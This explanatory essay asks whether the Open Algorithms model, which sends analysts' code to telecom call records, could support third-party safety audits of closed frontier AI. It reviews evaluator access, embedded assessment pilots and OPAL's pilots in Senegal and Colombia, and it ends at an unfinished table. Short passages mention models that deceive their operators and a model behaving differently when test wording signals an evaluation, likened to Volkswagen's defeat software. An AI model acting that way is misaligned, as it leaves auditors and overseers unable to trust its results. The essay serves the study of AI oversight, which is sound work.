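# Running analyses behind the provider's firewall: can the Open Algorithms model support third-party safety audits of frontier AI?

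## The problem of auditing a model the auditor cannot hold

In a third-party safety audit, a person or organisation that did not build an AI model examines the model or its developer's safety claims. Auditors of the most capable language models check, for example, whether a model gives useful help with biological weapons, is skilled at breaking into computer networks, or tends to deceive the people who run it. The strongest of these models are closed, which means the provider, the company that built the model, keeps it on its own or rented machines and lets nobody else copy it. The auditor therefore has to work with whatever access the provider allows.

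One proposed way around this problem comes from Open Algorithms (OPAL), a project begun with telecom operators. Outsiders analyze call records by sending approved code to the operator, and the records never leave the operator's servers. Whether the same arrangement could work for AI audits depends a good deal on what a model physically is and on what each side wants to hide from the other.

### The parts of a model

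A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given some input, it calculates a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. The software builds an answer by picking one token, adding it to the text and running the calculation again. The calculation consists mostly of multiplying and adding with a huge set of stored numbers, called weights. During training, the developer's software sets the weights by comparing the model's predictions with real text, adjusting the weights to improve the predictions, and repeating this a great many times. Later, smaller rounds of training, called fine-tuning, make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

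A model's weights are files that do nothing until inference code loads them and computes an output from a given input. Anyone with the weights and code to run them has the model, and needs nothing more from the provider to use it without limit or fine-tune away its refusals. As the inference code runs, it also produces many intermediate numbers, called activations. Unlike the weights, these change with every input, and researchers read them for signs of what the model is computing that its final answer may not show.

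Outside users normally reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface). They send text to the provider's servers, where the model runs, and receive text back. An auditor who can do only this has black-box access. An auditor with white-box access can read or change the model's internal computations or weights. Grey-box access covers the range in between, such as seeing the token probabilities along with the text. Providers also usually add hidden instructions and filters around the model, and an outsider cannot tell from a reply which set of weights produced it.

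Two cryptographic tools are relevant to that uncertainty. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its hash. The same file always yields the same hash, changing a single bit yields a completely different one, and for the functions in standard use there is no known practical way to make a second file that matches. Two people can therefore check whether their files are identical by comparing hashes. A digital signature shows who vouches for a piece of content. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that content. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest checking hashes or signatures before an evaluation begins, to catch the substitution of a simpler or tamer model. This works well when both sides can read the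 file, but when the weights stay with the provider, the auditor must at first trust the hash the provider reports.

### What an outside audit adds

Evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities and for propensity (whether it pursues goals its developer did not intend, or cheats at its tasks). They also try to break its safeguards and run "uplift" studies, which measure how much it helps a malicious person do real harm. This list comes from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded paper from the British defence think tank RUSI.

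Providers run many of the same tests themselves, with full access to the model and far more knowledge of how it was built, but they have a commercial interest in the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described what outsiders can contribute in a 2025 report. Outsiders can confirm the provider's results by rerunning its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from them, and they can investigate the same question with their own methods. They can also provide expertise the company lacks, such as in biosecurity, though this is closer to consultancy than to audit. The Forum gives the example of a provider whose model falls just below a threshold for dangerous autonomous research. Someone who reruns those tests may find that small changes in wording change the result, or that the scoring method had an unnoticed bias.

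None of this is enough to make outside testing reliable. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that there are many questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

A public benchmark is a fixed, published set of questions with a scoring rule. Anyone can run it on any model they can reach, and the scores are comparable, but it seldom addresses the particular claim a provider has made about a particular model. An auditor can choose questions to fit that claim, follow up odd behaviour, ask for documents, and keep the questions from the public, though keeping them from the provider is harder.

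### Secrets on both sides

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the fullest account of the difficulty. P_M is the set of information the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E is the set the evaluator requires from the owner. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Similarly, P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep from the owner, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. The problem is *mutual* when both overlaps, P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M, are non-empty. "Information" here includes facts, access to files and models, and assurances, such as that the model under test is the one customers use.

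Providers' first concern is protecting the model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues, using figures from 2024, put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars, and a leaked copy cannot be recalled. Providers also guard the model's design, their training methods, their training data (partly for fear of copyright claims) and the details of their safeguards, because those details would help anyone trying to get around them.

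An auditor would want much of this. A version of the model without safety training shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. Token probabilities let the auditor calculate an average score directly instead of asking the same question many times. Training data help the auditor tell reasoning from memory. Bucknall and colleagues note that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, but that the web has whole collections of TikZ animals.

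A competitor can sometimes copy a model without its files through distillation, which means sending the model large numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models through the API. Researchers have also worked out part of the internal structure of a commercial model from the token probabilities its API returned. Providers therefore have some reason to be cautious even about grey-box access.

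The auditor's main secret is the test itself. If the questions enter the training data of a later model, that model can score well because it has seen them before, and its score no longer measures how it handles new problems. This is called test contamination, and it can happen without bad faith if someone later adds a log of API traffic to a training set. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Some providers offer customers an option under which they retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether evaluators get this option, or how anyone would verify that the provider honours it. Their argument rests on incentives and on what an API makes possible; they report no case of a provider training on an auditor's questions.

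A serious test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon may also contain details useful to an attacker, so leaking the test could do harm even if later scores were unaffected.

An auditor's methods can need as much protection as its questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a comparison. Software in the cars inferred that an official test was under way from the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and then changed how the emission controls worked. An AI provider could adapt to a test more easily, because it usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and runs the model on its own machines.

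Telling the provider more about an audit may improve it. After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour had it known their approach in greater detail. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this kind of openness can improve an audit, but to keep the evaluator independent, they would rather give it deeper access and let it rediscover a few things. That seems right for a fixed set of test questions, which lose their value once the provider has seen them, but secrecy matters much less for a review of documents.

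The conflict is hard to resolve because the provider has a legitimate reason to watch the auditor. It wants to know that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits and not secretly extracting the model. The simplest way to find out is to look at what the auditor sends, but this reveals the auditor's questions to the provider.

### Three ordinary arrangements

Testing through the API protects the provider best, because the weights stay on its servers and only what clever querying can extract may leak. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as medium for ordinary queries and high for read access to the internals, though these ratings are expert judgements that they describe as indicative. The auditor is at a disadvantage because every question passes through the provider's servers, the internals are hidden, and the replies cannot prove that the provider is serving the auditor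 the same model as its customers. Bucknall and colleagues note that the provider has an incentive to swap models, since the version that sells best may not be the one that does best in tests.

If the provider hands over the weights, the auditor can privately run any test on its own machines, as deeply as it likes, provided it can afford the hardware. The provider then depends entirely on the auditor's security. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Even with a set of weights, the auditor cannot tell from them alone whether the provider is using the same set to serve the public.

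Working on the provider's premises is a compromise that Tlaie and Farrell prefer on security grounds, because the provider keeps control of access and the weights are less likely to leave the building. In March 2025, they thought it was not yet feasible as a general system, because states would resist foreign inspectors and no international body exists to send them. But they thought voluntary visits were possible, and these had begun by late 2026.

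*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit evaluator Transluce in November 2026, sets out the terms of one such visit, which puts staff on site for six weeks from early December. They get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw chains of thought (the working text a model writes before its answer) and some internal evaluations. OpenAI approves the people, decides on requests for further access, and supplies the devices and infrastructure. It may ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish anything about internal-only models. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will send an unredacted version of its report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

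These terms are decent for examining the provider's own evidence but poor for running a secret test. Transluce can use some of its own tools and evaluations, but it will run them on infrastructure that OpenAI provides.

### Who has which access in late 2026

Hurel and colleagues use a three-level scale of evaluator access. At AL1 the evaluator can query the model and read basic documentation. AL2 adds partial views of the internals, such as token probabilities, and sometimes permission to fine-tune. AL3 is full white-box access to weights, activations and training data, along with the provider's internal documentation. Few outsiders have had anything close to AL3 access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes third-party evaluation up to then as mostly pre-release testing through external interfaces. Apollo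 Research, an evaluator, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) shortly before release, when some of the worst risks may already have arisen inside the company.

Government bodies have their own arrangements. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary cooperation with the institute and its American counterpart.

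In September 2026, the limits on outside evaluators' access seemed about to loosen. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that leading companies committed to giving them "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking, among other things, that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings.

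OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI promises "some of the same internal resources" its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR is to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) from samples of its checkpoints and records, and Goodfire is to analyse model internals. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months, with "scoped" access.

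Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of what was promised. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too far to reach a conclusion.

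No common rule determines how much access an evaluator gets, so each evaluator has to negotiate its own. Hurel and colleagues found that access decisions remain ad hoc. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting weights and training data.

Tlaie and Farrell describe another level of access, called "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run arbitrary processes on the model without copying its weights. An auditor's program might read the activations on the provider's machines and send back a single number. If the results stay small, the weights would be nearly as safe as behind an API, and the auditor could examine the model in much more depth. The auditor's own secrets would be less safe, since a provider will want to read an outsider's code before running it. Bucknall and colleagues raise this objection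 to an earlier proposal that required the provider to view and approve all the audit code. It is also an open question whether an auditor who sends code instead of receiving the model can have good reason to believe the results.

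## How Open Algorithms works with telephone records

OPAL's designers built it around call detail records. A telecom operator creates one, mainly for billing, each time a customer makes or receives a call. The record includes the time, the other number and the mast that carried the call. Because the operator knows where its masts are, a few months of one customer's records show roughly where that customer has been.

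The same records, aggregated over a whole population, are useful to people who have no interest in any individual. Researchers have used them to follow people displaced by the earthquake in Haiti and to study how human movement spreads malaria. Statisticians would also like to use them. Emmanuel Letouzé, one of OPAL's founders, told The Innovator in *A New Take On Privacy By Design* that a census comes every ten years and that nobody has a good idea of where people are in between.

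During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, qualified researchers did not get telephone records in time, even though operators, their trade association and UN agencies all tried to arrange access. People gave privacy as one of the main reasons. De Montjoye, Gambs and colleagues (2018), some of whom were among those researchers, describe this in *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data*.

### Why deleting the names is not enough

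An operator could pseudonymise its records before sharing them by replacing each customer's name and phone number with a random code. This protects people poorly because their movements are so distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues examined fifteen months of records from 1.5 million people, in which each entry gave only the mast and the hour. According to MIT News, they took a sample of customers' movement traces and drew random points from each. Four points were enough to single out one person in the whole dataset for 95% of the traces.

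Making the data coarser helps surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would keep about four fifths of the original uniqueness.

A unique trace has no name attached. To identify the person, an attacker must already know a few of their places and times, perhaps from location-tagged posts or from seeing them make a call. Once those points match a trace, the attacker also has everything else in it.

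Some researchers objected that 1.5 million people is a small dataset and that few people could be singled out in a national one. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of some 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records from a million people. They drew larger and larger samples and measured the share of people whom a given number of known points singles out. With three points, the share fell from 98% among 100,000 people to 93% among a million. With four points, it was still 98% among a million people, and they estimated 93% for a population of 60 million using a statistical model based on the same records.

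That last figure is an extrapolation, and the three could prove only a weaker result. The share falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line extended from the slope near a million people can only underestimate it. For 60 million people, the line gives a share of at least 22% with four points and at least 87% with five. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that people move independently of one another. But even 22% is far above the 5% risk that the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

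El Emam got a much lower figure by assuming that everyone who is not unique has exactly one double in the data. Farzanehfar and colleagues show that this assumption always gives the lowest possible estimate. When they applied his method to 200,000 people and two known points, it predicted that 30% of a million people would be unique, but the true share was about 70%.

De Montjoye also helped design OPAL, so part of the case against anonymisation comes from someone with an alternative to offer. But other researchers have also contributed to that case, for instance by matching supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to named people.

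Anonymisation also removes a good deal of information. *OPAL*, a November 2017 article by De Cordes, de Montjoye and Smoreda in a newsletter of the operator Orange, describes the new system and compares two studies of travel. Planning a bridge requires data on journeys within one city at peak times, while fighting malaria requires data on movements between the regions with the most cases. An operator that anonymises its data once, before release, would have to foresee every use.

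### Four forms of access

The 2018 paper by de Montjoye and 20 colleagues, several of them from telecom companies, sets out four ways to let outsiders use the records. All four assume the outsider needs only statistics about groups, so they would not suit a company that wants to target advertisements or decide on somebody's loan.

Limited release is closest to ordinary data sharing. The operator takes a sample of customers, changes the codes that identify them from time to time, blurs times and places a little, and gives a copy to researchers who have signed a contract. After that, the operator has no technical control over what happens to the copy.

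An operator can also publish pre-computed indicators, such as the number of phones near each mast or the flows of people between regions. A variant is to publish synthetic data, which are artificial records that share chosen statistical properties with the real ones. Both can be open to everybody, but outsiders can't use them to answer new questions.

Under remote access, analysts work on the records from a distance while the records stay on the operator's premises. The operator monitors the analysts' work and checks what they take out. Because the operator keeps this control, it can leave the records nearly intact and let analysts use them almost in real time.

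In question-and-answer access, the form OPAL uses, the analyst submits each question as code and never handles the records. The system checks the answer before sending it back. Because all questions arrive in a standard form, software can do much of the checking and log every algorithm with its settings.

The table gives the main threat that de Montjoye and colleagues see in each model and the users for whom they recommend it.

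| Model | Main remaining threat | Recommended for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | Someone re-identifies customers in the copy, possibly all of them | Small to medium groups of moderately trusted researchers doing exploratory work | Orange's Data for Development challenges |
| Pre-computed indicators | The figures expose a group, such as an ethnic minority, to stigma or discrimination | Open release of well-established, stable measures | Maps of population flows made during the Ebola outbreak |
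| Remote access | Someone re-identifies one targeted customer | Highly trusted analysts who need nearly current data | Study of movements after the Nepal earthquake |
| Question-and-answer | Someone breaks into the server | Medium to large numbers of users with more formalised questions | OPAL |

These are expert judgements, and several of the experts were building OPAL at the time. The experts accept that an attacker might still infer something about one person from the answers, but rate that risk as moderate if the operator has other defences.

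The paper favors question-and-answer access, the model OPAL uses, for fairly standard questions from many users, and remote access for a few highly trusted people, so its table isn't a ranking with OPAL at the top. A safety audit usually involves one provider and a handful of auditors, so in that respect it looks more like the case for remote access.

### Where the idea came from

The question-and-answer model began with a design in which each person, instead of a company, held their own data. In *openPDS*, de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014) described a personal data store, which is server space that a person controls and that collects location, call and sensor data from their phone. A second component, SafeAnswers, let other people's software use the data without copying it.

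The SafeAnswers paper gives the example of a music app that chooses songs to suit its user's tastes and current activity. Normally the app would collect data on the user's phone and send them to the company. With SafeAnswers, the developer writes a small module, and the user installs it in her data store after checking which data it will use and what sort of answers it will return. The module runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. It reads the raw data there and sends out only the title of the next song.

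The store protects people by releasing very little data. A song title is far less likely to single someone out than months of coordinates. De Montjoye and colleagues write that this turns a hard anonymisation problem into "a more tractable security one".

Two small field studies had used openPDS. One monitored people with diagnosed mental health problems, along with a comparison group, through their smartphones for a month. The other, still under way when the paper was published, involved 70 young parents in and around Trento, Italy. Participants in the first study rated their comfort with the data collection at 4 out of 5 on average. This is evidence about whether people will accept such a system, but the paper reports no attempt to break into it. The paper lists unsolved problems, including how to check automatically, or even partly automatically, what a module does with the data. A dishonest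 app might also submit many queries and piece the answers together.

OPAL kept the mechanism of openPDS, but a committee gives approval instead of each person. All customers' records stay together on the operator's servers, and the answers describe groups of people.

### One question from start to finish

The 2018 paper gives the simple example of asking how many people travelled from city A to city B between two dates. In the design de Cordes and colleagues describe, an analyst would first look for a suitable algorithm in OPAL's open library. If the library has one, she only has to fill in the cities and dates. Otherwise, somebody must write an algorithm and publish it for other scientists to review.

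With the OPAL Project's code library, *opalalgorithms* (2018), a developer writes an algorithm as a Python function called "map", which takes one customer's record and the settings of the request. For the travel question, the function could return one if the record places the phone in city A and later in city B within the chosen dates, and zero otherwise. The developer has no real records to test the function on, so the library includes a program that generates synthetic ones. PySyft, the software used in later pilots of remote AI audits, also relies on stand-ins of this kind, known as mock objects.

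The algorithm then goes through technical certification. Reviewers check its performance and its compliance with the privacy rules by reading the code and using automatic tools.

An ethics committee in the country concerned then considers what the answers will be used for. De Cordes and colleagues thought this necessary because a statistic can do harm even if it reveals nothing about any one person. For example, a count of travellers might show where members of a persecuted minority are fleeing. The committee also weighs national security and the operator's own economic interests. Its members include technicians, lawyers, people from civil society and representatives of the operator.

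The operator still makes the final decision, because the platform runs only algorithms that the committee has validated and the operator has then selected. The operator can also cut off outside access completely. De Cordes and colleagues mention doing so during political instability and armed conflict, which may be when outsiders most want answers.

Once the analyst has permission, she sends her request through an API. The platform checks who she is and runs the function in a sandbox, separately on each customer's pseudonymised record. It gives the customers new pseudonyms on every run, which makes it harder to link results across runs. Handling one customer at a time keeps an algorithm from gathering many people's records, but it probably also makes some questions harder to answer, such as how often two customers were in the same place.

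The platform then adds up the ones and gets, in the paper's example, 3159. Before releasing this number, the system can check that enough people contributed to it, and can round it or add random noise. De Montjoye and colleagues would consider a system reasonable if it combined some validation of the code with strict control over how it aggregates results and carefully added noise. As of February 2020, OPAL's software has a separate privacy service for this step, which OPAL Project's *OPAL-Docker* (2020) lists alongside the user interface, the algorithm store, the database and the parts that schedule and run the computation.

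Finally, the platform signs the answer, records the query and returns "3159" to the analyst. She can use the signature to confirm where the number came from, but not that the operator ran the published code or used a full set of records. She has to trust the operator on both points, which is usually reasonable for questions about travel between cities, because the operator has little to gain from a wrong number.

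*OPAL's vision to leverage data for societal development* (Pentland and Letouzé, 2017) describes a more modest initial phase, in which users would choose from pre-determined indicators, such as population density, and algorithms that the project had already developed. Both men used the phrase "sending the code to the data" for OPAL, but it fits the project's ambition better than this initial phase.

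It is hard to say how well the platform performs. Orange's article gives a capacity of 10 million customers over several years, but this was a design goal set before the pilots ran. *OPAL* (Oehmichen, Jain and colleagues, 2019), written by the engineers who built the system, describes a modular platform with several layers of privacy protection and uses population density as its worked example. It also reports scaling tests, which no outside group appears to have repeated.

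### The pilots in Senegal and Colombia

Five organisations founded the project: Orange, the MIT Media Lab, Imperial College London, the World Economic Forum and Data-Pop Alliance, a group that promotes the use of large datasets in development work. They started with a grant of $250,000 from the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data and a World Bank trust fund. The French development agency then provided 1.5 million euros. The project worked with Orange's local company, Sonatel, in Senegal and with Telefónica in Colombia. The national statistics office was also a partner in each country.

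The organisers consulted people extensively through interviews and workshops. *Open Algorithms*, a brief by Ricard for Data-Pop Alliance, describes a workshop in Dakar in January 2017 with 48 participants and one in Bogotá that June with 35. Together, the interviews and workshops produced 46 ideas for using the data in Senegal and 40 in Colombia. Participants tended to assume that the engineers would eventually solve the technical problems. They worried more about who would govern the system and whether politicians would take it over.

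Each country therefore got a council for ethics and development, known by its French and Spanish initials, CODE. Workshop participants wanted it to advise on priorities, privacy and sensitive cases. They doubted that one council would be representative enough, so they also asked for a separate body to choose its members and for expert committees on individual topics.

In Colombia, Fundación Ideas para la Paz, which studies the country's armed conflict, represented civil society on the council meant to oversee the platform's users, and was also going to be one of the first users. It wanted to estimate displacement, see where small-scale drug dealing moved after a police operation, and find out which prisons were connected to extortion by telephone. The last two are close to police work, and a council might well want to refuse or restrict them, but a member that had proposed them would not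 be the right one to decide.

Orange planned to release a first version in June 2017 and a second that December, according to its slides hosted by IPAR (2024), a Senegalese research organisation that also signed up as a test user. In Ricard's brief, these dates had slipped to the end of 2017 and the middle of 2018.

The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *OPAL Case Study* (2019) is the fullest record of what the pilots achieved. During 2018, the partners signed the main contracts, set up the councils and obtained approval from the data protection authorities. Both countries had servers and a demonstration version with three algorithms. Two years of call records were available in Senegal and three years in Colombia. In Senegal, the platform ran from end to end on real data and was undergoing security tests.

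Evidence of actual use is much harder to find. When the case study was written, the project was contracting and interviewing its first test users in Senegal, including the statistics office, IPAR and the French development agency, which was also paying for the pilots. The case study describes what these users planned to do; IPAR, for instance, intended to map weekly markets and learn how people travel to them. The Global Partnership divides such collaborations into three stages and placed OPAL in the second, before any effect on decisions. It hoped to write a follow-up about the third.

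There are other signs that the system ran, but they give little information about how much it was used. The Innovator's article mentions the launch of an initial version in Senegal. Jain, one of the engineers, writes on his website that partners helped deploy the platform in both countries, but he gives no number of users or queries.

Almost all of this information comes from people with a stake in the project. The Global Partnership had helped to fund OPAL and wrote its case study with Data-Pop Alliance. Nobody independent appears to have published an evaluation of the pilots' security, the accuracy of their answers or their usefulness to a government. Data-Pop Alliance lists one outside study among OPAL's resources, Arruda D'alva and Paraná (2024), in *Official statistics and big data in Latin America*. Its three case studies examine the conflicts that arise when statisticians depend on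 data that companies control, rather than whether OPAL's safeguards work.

The pilots are therefore reasonable evidence that an operator, a regulator and a local committee can agree on such a system, and that it can process real records. They are weak evidence of how it would hold up under regular use by many people, the situation de Montjoye and colleagues had recommended it for.

### What happened to OPAL afterwards

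The founders planned to begin a two-year trial phase in 2019, with at least one more country and at least $2 million in new funding. They then wanted to move on to banks, insurers and hospitals, and to reach as many as ten countries by 2025.

Instead, in early 2020 they asked Flowminder, a non-profit that had analysed phone records after disasters in Haiti and Nepal, to take over leadership of OPAL for mobile operators. The public code dates from about the same time, and the main repositories are labelled "Code as of 20-02-2020". Flowminder announced a programme with the operator Digicel Haiti, supervised by governance and ethics boards.

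Flowminder's version combines a new web platform with FlowKit, its own software for analysing call records. When it announced the programme, Flowminder listed four operators and the Mozambican regulator as FlowKit users. They were already using FlowKit, so they should not count as adopters of the platform Oehmichen and colleagues built. Flowminder seems to have taken over mostly the concept and the name.

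Data-Pop Alliance also still uses the name OPAL, but for something broader. Its *OPAL for Public Data and Good* describes a system that helps governments and aid organisations make decisions and coordinate their work. The pilot in Senegal, OPAL for Flood, uses satellite images, other datasets and reports from residents to predict floods, alert people and assign tasks to officials. The organisation still promotes the principle of sending code to the data, but the projects it lists as applications appear, from its descriptions, to rely on other methods. In Morocco, for example, it used Google search trends, satellite observation and a survey on Facebook. None of the descriptions mentions running an outsider's code on an operator's call records.

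## The argument for carrying the model over to AI, premise by premise

OPAL used only telephone records, but much the same arrangement has since appeared in AI. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how it works in PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. A researcher remotely proposes a question, and the model's owner approves it. The researcher then receives the answer and learns nothing else about the owner's systems.

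An arrangement like this can support a third-party safety audit if five premises hold:

1. Access: the auditor can write the safety question as code that the provider is able to run.
2. Code: the auditor can confirm that the provider ran the approved code unaltered.
3. Model: the code ran on the model that matters, usually the one that customers or the provider's own staff use.
4. Answers: informative results can leave the provider's systems without giving the model away.
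5. Approval: the provider cannot block or shape questions and results that it finds unwelcome.

If all five premises hold, the provider can keep its weights and the auditor can have good reason to believe the results. If Access holds for only some safety questions, the audit covers only those. If Code or Model fails, a dishonest provider can produce whatever result it likes. A failure of Approval is harder to notice, because every result might be correct even though the provider has picked the questions. A drug company can mislead doctors in the same way by publishing only the trials that went well.

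### What OPAL established and what it assumed

OPAL's designers had good grounds for Access, at least for telephone records. De Cordes and colleagues reviewed research on mobile data and found that the statistics researchers want most tend to be aggregates, such as flows of people between regions, which are fairly easy to code. The pilot platform in Senegal also ran on real records.

The designers put much of their effort into Answers, using minimum group sizes and added noise. These methods are well founded, even without an independent evaluation of the pilots.

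On Approval, the pilots produced councils to judge requests, but the operator kept the final decision, so OPAL still relied on its goodwill.

OPAL assumed that Code would hold, and also the equivalent of Model, that the code ran on a full and true set of records. In *Open Algorithms for Identity Federation*, Hardjono and Pentland (2017) have the person asking sign the request and the data holder sign the answer, but neither signature proves what the data holder did in between. They say a shared OPAL system must address getting the correct result, but they leave this to operating rules and contracts that nobody had yet written.

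Similarly, the threats that de Montjoye and colleagues consider do not include an operator that lies about the answer.

### The reversal of roles

In OPAL, the operator protects its customers from the person asking the question. In a safety audit, the provider under examination holds the evidence and runs the machines that produce the result. It may lose customers or have to delay a release if the result is bad.

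Suppose OPAL's operator, data and platform stay the same, but the question is now how many customers the operator overcharged last year. Assume the platform holds the bills as well as the call records. An analyst writes a function that takes one customer's records, works out what the calls should have cost, and returns 1 if the bill was higher. The platform adds up the results. All of OPAL's protections for customers still work, and most customers would probably be glad to take part.

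Now suppose that the true answer is 400,000, and that the operator's managers know this and want a smaller number.

The operator could alter the data, since it wrote the records and keeps the only full set. If it charged people for longer calls than they made, it could store the longer times, and the function would find every bill correct. It could also leave out the customers on the worst tariff. Or it could keep the records as they are, run a different function, and report that result. The platform's signature would not show whether the reported number was true.

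Hashes would help a little. If the operator had to give a regulator a hash of each month's records, anyone who later compared the records with that hash could detect a change. But records that were false from the start would still match. Catching those takes evidence from outside the company, such as the logs on customers' phones or the record that a call to another network normally leaves there. A regulator could also make test calls and check the bills, provided the operator did not know which calls were tests.

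The managers could instead refuse to answer the question. OPAL's ethics committee has to weigh the operator's economic interests, which proof of overcharging would threaten, and the operator can still decline to run an algorithm that the committee has approved. Hardjono and Pentland write that a data provider "may always decline to respond", for instance because the data are unavailable or it has detected a series of related queries. Both are good reasons in a system for protecting privacy, but an analyst tracing overcharging to a particular month and tariff would have to send a series of related queries, which would give the operator a respectable excuse to stop her.

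Delay might be safer for the managers than refusal. They could ask for another review of the code or say that the servers are busy until after the annual results. Neither de Cordes and colleagues nor Hardjono and Pentland set a deadline for a decision. An outsider would also struggle to tell deliberate delay from ordinary delay. According to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, IPAR's contract with Sonatel took time largely because this kind of relationship with a company was new.

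Even an honest operator's privacy rules could hide part of the answer. If the operator had overcharged a dozen people on a rare tariff, a minimum group size rule might keep that figure from leaving the platform.

Most of what might stop the managers lies outside OPAL. They could face prosecution for fraud, an employee might talk, and a regulator might have the power to seize the records. An AI auditor usually has no such power. Bucknall and colleagues point out that outside evaluations depend on voluntary agreements, and a provider that dislikes the terms can walk away. Taking a copy of the weights would also defeat the arrangement's purpose of keeping them behind the provider's firewall.

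The platform could still help answer the overcharging question. The operator may have overcharged people because of a software fault that nobody noticed, and an honest management would then run the code and learn from the result. An AI provider can likewise be honest but mistaken about its model. How much the unproven premises matter therefore depends on whether the audit is meant to find errors or deception.

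In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction with four levels of assurance. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out material deception only at the highest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at the lowest level and thought the top two were not yet feasible. An unmodified OPAL for AI would fall near the bottom of this scale, since the auditor would have to trust the provider's account of what it ran and on which model.

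### How a model differs from a set of records

A call record stays the same whoever reads it, but a model computes a new output for each input. The wording of a test may be enough to make the model behave differently than it does with ordinary users. Training can produce this difference even if nobody at the company intended it. Confirming that the provider loaded the right weights therefore establishes only part of the Model premise. The auditor also needs to know which hidden instructions and filters were in place, and whether the test looked enough like ordinary use.

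OPAL can run a function on every customer's data and get a complete count, but nobody can run a model on every possible input. A safety test therefore always covers a sample, and someone has to judge whether that sample is good. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

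The information that needs protecting also differs. Telephone companies have commercial secrets, and de Cordes and colleagues name competitive risks as one reason why outsiders have had so little access to the companies' data. But OPAL is mainly meant to protect personal information, and an average over thousands of customers can conceal each individual. Averaging a model's answers over thousands of questions, however, describes the model more precisely, which is useful to an auditor and possibly to a competitor. Rules about group size therefore do little to protect the model, and the provider has to consider how much information leaves in total.

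Unlike an OPAL analyst, who usually has nothing to hide, an auditor often has secret test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares these to exam questions that a student must not see early. The auditor could publish the scoring code and hide only the questions, but the provider would then have to approve a program without seeing all its inputs.

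### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, offer a general theory of such arrangements. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces previously agreed rules about who may know what and when, and what they may do with it. In a secret ballot, for example, everyone learns the total without learning how anyone else voted. Several of the researchers worked at OpenMined, so the theory has close ties to the software later used in audits.

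Trask and colleagues see three obstacles to building such systems. The copy problem is that anyone who receives a copy of some information can usually do what they like with it, which is the reason for keeping a model's weights on the provider's servers. The bundling problem is that people often have to reveal extra information to make one fact believable. For example, a driver who proves her age with a licence also reveals the address on it. A trusted third party can look at everything and report only the relevant fact, but then somebody has to watch the third party, which is the recursive oversight problem.

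The theory divides the task into five components, which Trask and colleagues illustrate with a letter. The table lists these components beside the premises of the audit argument.

| Component | Meaning | In a letter | In an AI audit | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
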